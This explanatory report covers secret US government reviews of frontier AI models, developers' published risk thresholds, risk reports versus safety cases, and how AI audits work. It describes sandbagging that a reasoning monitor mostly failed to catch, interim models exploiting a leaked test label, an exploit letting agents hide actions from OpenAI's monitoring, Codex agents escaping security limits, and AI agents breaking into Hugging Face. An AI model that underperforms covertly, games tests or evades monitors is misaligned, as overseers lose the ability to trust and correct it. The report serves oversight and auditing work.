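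Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post on X by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the government had just denied having any system of permits.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, according to The Information. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, one that advises the president on science and technology and one headed by the national cyber director. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.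 TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

When the preview began on 26 June, OpenAI told the public that the government had requested the limit and that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. About 20 government-approved organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not name them publicly. On access for everyone else, the company said only that it hoped to release the model more widely in the coming weeks.

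Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI was clearly reluctant. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI argued that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, but that accepting it was the strongest path to wider availability. This reasoning makes sense only if OpenAI thought the government could delay the launch.

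The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cited a report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with executives. The public therefore learned that GPT-5.6 had passed the tests, but not what they were. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended.

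OpenAI's customers had to wait for something new, whereas Anthropic's lost a tool they were already using. De Mooy lists universities, health systems and banks among the organisations that depend on frontier models, and those that relied on Fable 5 had no warning.

### Who gets early access

In August, De Mooy wrote that roughly 100 organisations had approved access and found no published criteria for choosing them. A former White House AI staffer also wrote of "100 companies" in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Neither names the organisations or explains which models the figure covers. The GPT-5.6 preview included far fewer, so there may be several lists. Early access helps organisations protect themselves. A bank, for example, can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before an attacker has a comparable one.

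Developers had been choosing early users themselves before the government became involved. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners in April so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release. In September, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

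In these announcements, the companies disclosed little about eligibility, hardly more than the government did. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic gives the purpose of Glasswing and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners, but a hospital could not tell from the post whether it would qualify. OpenAI's phrase "a small group of testers" indicates the size of the group but not the qualifications for joining it.

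Developers were more open than the government about their reasons for restricting access. Anthropic explained that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts, so anyone could debate whether this justified the restriction. A customer refused by one developer can also try another, while the government can restrict every American developer at once.

The two kinds of list are now hard to separate. When Mythos 5 returned in June, a user needed both a place in Anthropic's programme and the government's approval. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with officials to extend access to other domestic and foreign partners. A foreign partner still waiting might not have known whether to ask Anthropic or the government. The executive order makes joint selection part of the framework, so this confusion could recur with later models.

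### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished but gave no details. The next day officials briefed companies at the White House and told them the framework would stay private, according to Semafor. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller companies. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself. Both accounts can be true if the smaller companies attended only part of the day. The White House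 did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons for secrecy.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Her source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model, several groups of officials review it, and it stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's staff have limited access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework.

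If these reports are accurate, the executive order is a poor guide to the actual rules. The order bases coverage on cyber capability and doesn't exempt open-weight models. The reported exemption is also hard to explain on security grounds, since a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The five senators, all Democrats, had written to six senior officials on 3 August. They made nine requests, including requests for the standards for restricting a model, the legal powers involved, the officials responsible, the criteria for lifting a restriction, and the legal basis for any changes the government asks a developer to make. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format would have let officials explain the process while protecting the tests.

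The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers. They worried mainly that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may switch to Chinese ones. Some of their evidence is thin. They note that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5, but share prices move for many reasons. They also cite the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July, which used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. That example is more about overcautious safeguards than secret rules, although the senators suggest that developers may be overcautious because they fear the government's hidden process.

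On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but conceded that there might be good reasons to withhold some portions. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and its legal basis.

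The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and there is no sign that the White House had released it or publicly answered the senators by early December. The administration has meanwhile taken two other steps, but neither gives the public the rules for reviewing models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new force told developers in October to report incidents. Companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September have promised to appoint internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

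Congress may have more success. Wiblin describes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* how the Democrats won both chambers in November. The senators' party will therefore control the committees from January 2027 and can hold hearings and demand documents. A law requiring publication would be harder to pass, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and the Democrats will have 56 seats.

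### The end of public reports from CAISSI

Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISSI, the government's testing body, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed, according to De Mooy. Those reports might have given outsiders some idea of how reviews were going. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had been told to stop. The reports had not resumed when the Associated Press covered the body in November.

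By then CAISSI had no permanent head. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the body more influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

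A complete halt to publication is hard to defend on security grounds. CAISSI had published assessments before, so its staff had already had to decide what was safe to include.

The halt also gives developers more control over what the public hears. Anthropic wrote in June that CAISSI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This may be accurate, but the public had to rely on the tested company's account. A developer that received a bad result would have less reason to publish it.

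### What confidentiality protects

The administration has not made a public case for secrecy. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) gives the strongest argument for it, which is that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. An attacker who knew that reviewers tested a model's ability to break into servers but not industrial machinery would know to try the machinery first. Publishing exact thresholds would also indicate how much hacking ability officials think the country's defences can withstand, and a developer could adjust a model to score just below them.

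Confidentiality can also make reviews faster and better informed. Officials who don't have to publish each revision can change the tests as soon as a new model makes them obsolete. *What Should Be Done*, which criticizes the current process, says that a safety standard issued in June might be irrelevant by September. Confidentiality can also protect trade secrets and encourage candour, which is especially important before a model's release.

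These are good reasons to withhold test tasks, exact scores, trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to withhold the rest of the framework. As The Next Web observes, an attacker gains little from learning that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes. De Mooy cites the precedent of American export rules, which have for decades included public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

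The precedent is helpful but inexact, because an exporter can read the bit length off a product's specification, whereas a developer has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. A precise public threshold might therefore reveal the test. De Mooy proposes a rough public screen based on computing power or capability, backed by classified tests.

The need for speed could justify the directive of 12 June, because officials who believe a model is dangerous can't wait weeks to write a full explanation. But it doesn't justify leaving out the details Anthropic needed, which officials could have sent securely.

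### What the critics want disclosed

Unpredictability is the critics' best-supported complaint. The government imposed both of the June restrictions before it had a framework. *What Should Be Done* argues that officials did not know what a developer would have to do to satisfy them, and that delay is expensive because developers recover a large share of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. The government could not have solved that problem in June by publishing its standard, because it had not settled on one. It has apparently had one since August, but a developer that was not at the briefing still has to guess what it is. The complaint covers the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the timetable, the possible outcomes and the conditions for lifting a restriction. Better notice of decisions and a right of appeal would also help.

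The complaint that the framework favours incumbents is narrower. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. The 28 organisations warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. The Next Web argues that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of this, and the government could do so without publishing anything. It is unclear who gains from excluding open-weight models. Their developers avoid the trouble of a review, but Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

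Critics from opposing political camps say the result amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Both organisations signed the September letter. The Center accepts that the action may have been legitimate but worries about abuse, such as officials secretly making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it without published criteria.

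The text of the order contradicts these critics, but what happened in June and July largely supports them. A developer that has watched the government shut down a rival's model within hours has a strong reason to wait for permission. It is harder to judge whether this is still true. Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release in July, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so to help or out of caution. The arrangement also lacks some protections that a good licensing system would provide, such as published criteria and a written decision.

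The table compares the two cases for each part of the framework.

| Part of the framework | Case for withholding it | Case for disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and exact thresholds | Strong: attackers could find the gaps, and developers could train to the test | Weak for the public, stronger for cleared outside experts |
| Kinds of capability that trigger a review | Weak: the order already names cyber capabilities | Developers of any size could plan ahead |
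| Reviewers, time limits and possible outcomes | Very weak | Developers and customers could predict delays |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Weak | Rejected organisations could spot favouritism |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate: thieves would learn where to look for the model | Voters could see who benefits |
| Result of a review | Strong until the developer fixes the weakness, then weak | Customers could judge the risk, and outsiders could check that similar models get similar treatment |

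De Mooy also proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would reveal no tests or trade secrets, and they would show whether reviews stay within the 30-day limit and how often they end in restrictions.

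## How a model's risk class is decided and published

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their thresholds, whereas the US government sets its threshold for frontier models through a classified process. The two companies also decide which of their own models meet those thresholds, and a reader who wants to check a decision has to rely mostly on documents the company wrote. Checking is easier when the threshold is a number, which anyone can compare with a score, than when it is a description that someone has to interpret.

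### OpenAI's biology thresholds

OpenAI assigns High and Critical levels separately in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help.

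Four tests of practical laboratory knowledge inform the High decision. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
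| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a model can refuse a question it could have answered correctly. The result is an upper limit on how many questions the model could answer correctly. Astra passes two of the four thresholds without this adjustment and three with it. On the tacit knowledge test, which has only 60 questions, the adjustment adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers to Astra's 38.

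OpenAI concluded from the three passes that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It gives no rule for how many passes are enough, and it is considering retiring two of the tests because they may have become too easy for models. The thresholds are also less exact than they look. OpenAI took the 31% from a study of 36 virologists, in which the 78th percentile score was 30.8%. The 36.4% is the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists, so it depends on the top two or three scores.

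OpenAI uses four tests built on laboratory data to decide whether a model is Critical in biology. In one, the model predicts how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of 35 mammals. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored 0.42, and a version without the usual refusals scored 0.45. That result would be misleading only if the threshold were far too high. Astra came closer on a test of viral vector design, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It scored below the threshold on all four tests, so OpenAI did not classify it as Critical. Because the company published the numbers, a biologist who thinks 0.600 is too high can say so and show what would change.

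### Public thresholds with private tests

De Mooy offers export rules, which have public thresholds and classified assessment methods, as a precedent. The comparison with AI is inexact, but OpenAI's biology tests suggest that a similar arrangement can work. The company publishes the threshold, the score and a description of the test, but not all of the questions or data. It created the tacit knowledge questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never released them.

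Outsiders can compare Astra's score with the threshold, but they can't reproduce the score. A second tester with access to the questions can partly solve this. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, tested a pre-release version of Astra and reported 57.8% on its own virology test, close to OpenAI's 55.8%. SecureBio and OpenAI treated refusals differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The public learned of SecureBio's result through OpenAI's system card.

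A developer can also change its tests more easily than a government can change an export rule. OpenAI is replacing two of its three earlier Critical biology tests. In one of them, the model had to find the true binder among five candidate proteins without being told how many of them were true binders. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because the test's software contained the label "single_true". OpenAI disclosed this flaw and published results from both tests a final time. This gives readers some assurance that OpenAI wasn't dropping a test to avoid an awkward score, especially since Astra scored zero on the flawed one.

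### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI has a description instead of a number. The description turns on zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker, and on hardened systems, which have strong defences against attack. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
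- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how strong the defences must be.

OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical capabilities before it had confirmed the designation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out such capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, and the system card followed on 3 September, when the release began. Readers therefore got the detailed evidence 27 days after the first announcement, but OpenAI had tightened its controls before then.

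ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra's 100% was its most impressive score but one of the less useful pieces of evidence, because OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

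OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that the version it attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found, in under 12 hours, a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the operating system.

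It is unclear whether two products count as "many", and the outside evidence is mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could conclude that Astra was not yet Critical. OpenAI published Irregular's finding but did not explain how it reconciled that finding with its own. If OpenAI was wrong, it probably erred on the side of safety, since the higher class brought extra duties and delays. But the label also advertises the model's capability, so caution may not have been the only motive.

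OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their configurations and the details of the attacks because some systems might still be unpatched. This is a good reason for now. Once the makers have fixed the flaws, OpenAI could name the products, and the makers could confirm what Astra found.

### What the Critical class set in motion

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework for giving almost no information about the evaluations or about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and for leaving the response to Critical capabilities to be worked out later. In August 2026 the company had to put much of that response in place within weeks. It encrypted the saved weights of its Astra model, isolated the systems the model ran on, and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with alerts to staff who could stop it. The model also had to pass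 alignment tests before employees could use it widely. OpenAI delayed a large training run until 28 August and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on safeguards, and then OpenAI's leadership used an internal Safeguards Report to decide whether these safeguards were enough. The public received a summary without the details that might help attackers. According to the summary, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside organisations looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met the company's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which it then tried to fix. Because there is no published standard for a sufficient refusal rate, readers can confirm that Astra improved on its predecessor but not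 that it improved enough.

### Why "not reached" is harder to check

A model that fails to write a working exploit in a test might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

The model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing this on purpose. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology assumes that the model was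 trying, and its scores alone can't establish that.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic scientific training, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. In September 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-2 finding depends on a verbal definition that Anthropic had recently changed.

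ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. The earlier description focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In his post *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy itself. He also rejected the premise that a shortage of elite specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

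Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about the wording. A model that could save a team of ordinary virologists months of work but couldn't replace the best virologist in the world would meet the old description but not the new one. Anthropic could still be right that the change was a clarification if its staff had always applied the old wording this narrowly. Outsiders can compare the two texts but can't see how the staff applied the first. The company could settle the matter by publishing how it would classify its current models under each version.

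Anthropic also relies heavily on comparisons between models. In May 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance capability beyond that of its most capable model, and in July it made a similar judgement about Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the older model is below CB-2 and the newer one is no more capable, the newer one is below CB-2 too. This reasoning is valid, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one.

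The comparison must also cover the specific capability that creates the risk, because a model could be weaker overall and still provide more information about toxins. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz describes Opus 5 as matching or beating Fable 5 on many evaluations but weaker in offensive cyber work and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If he is right, Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5 is more secure than an overall comparison would suggest, and Anthropic should emphasise the biology results because they are the evidence for it.

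Since February 2026, the thresholds have mattered less on their own. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company now focuses less on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. When a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous risk report. This lets the company use evidence that test scores don't capture. In September, for example, Anthropic attributed part of its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It referred readers to its August risk report, whose public version is redacted.

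The table separates what readers can check in these cases from what they have to take on trust.

| Developer's claim | What a reader can check | What rests on the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is High in biology | The reported scores against the thresholds | How many passes are enough |
| Astra is not Critical in biology | All four reported scores fall short | Where to set the thresholds, and whether the model was trying |
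| Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | The reported scores now, and perhaps the flaws after their makers fix them | What "many" and "hardened" mean |
| Astra's safeguards are sufficient | Some improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol | How much protection is enough |
| An Opus model is below CB-2 | Whether the conclusion follows from the comparison | Whether the comparison is sound and the older model was below CB-2 |
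| The new CB-2 wording is a clarification | The difference between the two texts | How staff applied the old wording |

Developers still need some judgement alongside the numbers. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have qualified on a score that the company distrusts. A model that had memorised old flaws but could find no new ones might have qualified too. Developers can use judgement to allow for such problems, but their judgement can also be biased towards the result that lets a launch go ahead. Publishing the numbers and the reasons for departing from them would make that bias easier to spot.

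### Risk reports or safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The claim that a model is below CB-2 could be one step in such an argument. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that companies should concentrate on publishing the evidence for and against danger, and need not commit to a particular level of risk.

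His risk report would cover misbehaviour by models, security failures, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and any risk that the evidence is too limited to rule out. It should contain all the significant non-public information that would help an outsider estimate the danger. For CB-2, a safety case might rest on the claim that Opus 5 is no more capable than Fable 5. A risk report would add any biology tests on which Opus 5 did better, and the views of staff who thought the comparison was misleading.

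Greenblatt's main concern is that researchers who write a safety case, whose task is to argue that a model is safe, will tend to look for reasons to think so. He expects the company to go ahead even if they fail, so they will be under pressure to make a weak case look good. Risk reports can come under pressure too, but their stated purpose at least gives researchers a reason to look for bad news. Experts also disagree widely about the risks, so he argues that the underlying evidence is useful to more of them than a single argument would be. He also thinks current safety policies are so vague that proof of compliance would reveal little.

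Greenblatt himself gives the best reply, which is about the burden of proof. Missing evidence counts against release if a developer has to show that its model is safe, but it can look like good news if the developer only has to report what it knows. The developer also decides how hard to look. A company that ran no tests for sabotage could truthfully report that it had found no sign of it, and a politician might take that as permission to go ahead.

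Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs on developers. But he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not persuade anyone to take strong action. He offers no data for these predictions about companies and politics. The argument for requiring safety cases is strongest where a regulator can block a release, because a failed safety case would then have consequences. His argument is more persuasive where companies decide for themselves, as they mostly do now, since a risk report would at least give critics facts to use.

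Greenblatt also suggests that a developer might combine the two documents by including a safety case in its risk report, where others can criticise it, and should announce when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. This would answer much of the objection, because a gap in the evidence would then appear as a failure to show safety.

His proposal asks for more than Anthropic's risk reports provide. Ideally, outsiders who have the same access as employees and no financial conflict of interest would write the report. The company would publish its redaction policy, redact only dangerous information and trade secrets that have little bearing on risk, and flag any redaction that mattered to the risk estimate. He accepts that this would be expensive. He is sympathetic to requiring the full version only when AI can substantially speed up AI research, for instance by making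 algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, but he wants companies to start pilots well before then.

### Scoring the frameworks

The system cards for Astra and Opus show how two developers classified particular models, but the policies behind such decisions are easier to compare across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers each scored some of the criteria from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

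Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. The Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company exceeded 50% in any of the four groups. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately ambitious. A hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Developers can't easily claim that this score is out of reach, since each of those practices is already in use at some company.

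Several of the weakest results concern risk classes. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate update from an unjustified weakening unless the company publishes a log of changes and the reasons for them. The dispute over CB-2 is an example of this problem.

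The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so they can miss both good unpublished practice and broken promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company could also score well for having a threshold even if it had set it far too high. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped with the framework of G42, which ranked third.

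Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The third version might score lower because it relies less on fixed thresholds, even if the public learns more from the risk reports that came with it. Stelling and colleagues score only the framework, so Anthropic would get credit for promising to write a risk report but no extra credit for writing a detailed one.

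## How an AI safety audit is carried out

A safety framework records what a developer promises to do, and an audit should establish whether the developer does it. Someone appoints and pays the auditor, and the two sides agree on which claims she will check. The developer then gives her access, and she runs her tests and forms a judgement. The published report usually covers the tests and the conclusion but leaves out much of the rest.

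### From appointment to judgement

Developers normally choose their auditors and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, but they would still need Anthropic's goodwill to get access.

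Brundage and colleagues want the auditor's fee to be independent of her findings. They add that this isn't enough, because she may still expect to lose the next contract if her report is harsh. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that specialises in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that limit because it has so few possible clients. Outsiders can rarely check these financial ties, and some developers don't even name their evaluators.

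The next step is to decide what the audit covers. Suppose M's developer claims that its filters stop requests for help with cyberattacks. The auditor could confirm this for the public chatbot and miss a greater danger elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which people mistake a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole. The developer may have given one customer a version of M without filters, or loosened a filter the week after the test. M may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out in pieces when other software links its actions together. A thief might copy M's weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without filters. The report may list the systems the auditor examined, but readers won't know how many others the company has.

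Outside investigators can have very limited access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

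Other auditors get more access. Anthropic has given six researchers from METR company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the company's models. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access, while others, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews for Anthropic.

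Tests carried out with access to a company's internal systems can find serious faults. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026 to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they did not verify the fixes, so the public has only the company's word for them.

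The auditor then interprets her results. Suppose she sends 3,000 harmful requests to M and it refuses them all. By a standard statistical rule, she can be 95% confident that M answers fewer than about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of such requests. M could still answer as many as 1,000 out of a million. The rule assumes that the test requests resemble those M will get in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test.

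Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their questions, measures and criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust the standard to fit the result. The company could then correct factual errors in a draft report, and the auditors would record the company's objections and their own replies. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the company's comments corrected a mistake or softened a finding. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

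### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. An auditor may have more than one.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it lets her conclude about M |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She sends queries and reads the answers | M can do whatever she saw it do, and perhaps more |
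| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as how likely M was to choose each word | How close M came to giving a different answer |
| White-box | M's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and the ability to retrain it | How M holds up against stronger attacks, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Where M's faults came from, and how the developer dealt with them |

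Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access has several weaknesses. An auditor can try only a tiny share of M's possible inputs, so her queries can prove that a fault exists but not that M has none. She also can't study the system's parts separately, so when M refuses a request, she may not know whether its training or an outside filter was responsible. A developer that knows the test questions can correct M's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking M to explain its answers doesn't help much, because a language model's explanation often differs from how it actually reached the answer.

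White-box access allows stronger attacks. The auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect M's answer and use this to search for an input that makes M misbehave. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. An auditor who can retrain M can also find out what someone who stole it could do with it, since further training on a few harmful examples can almost completely undo a model's safety training.

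Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether M tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Queries alone would only give her examples, but with access to M's activations she can train a classifier to detect whether the user has revealed his politics. If the classifier fails, M probably isn't using that information. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect, and a better classifier might succeed.

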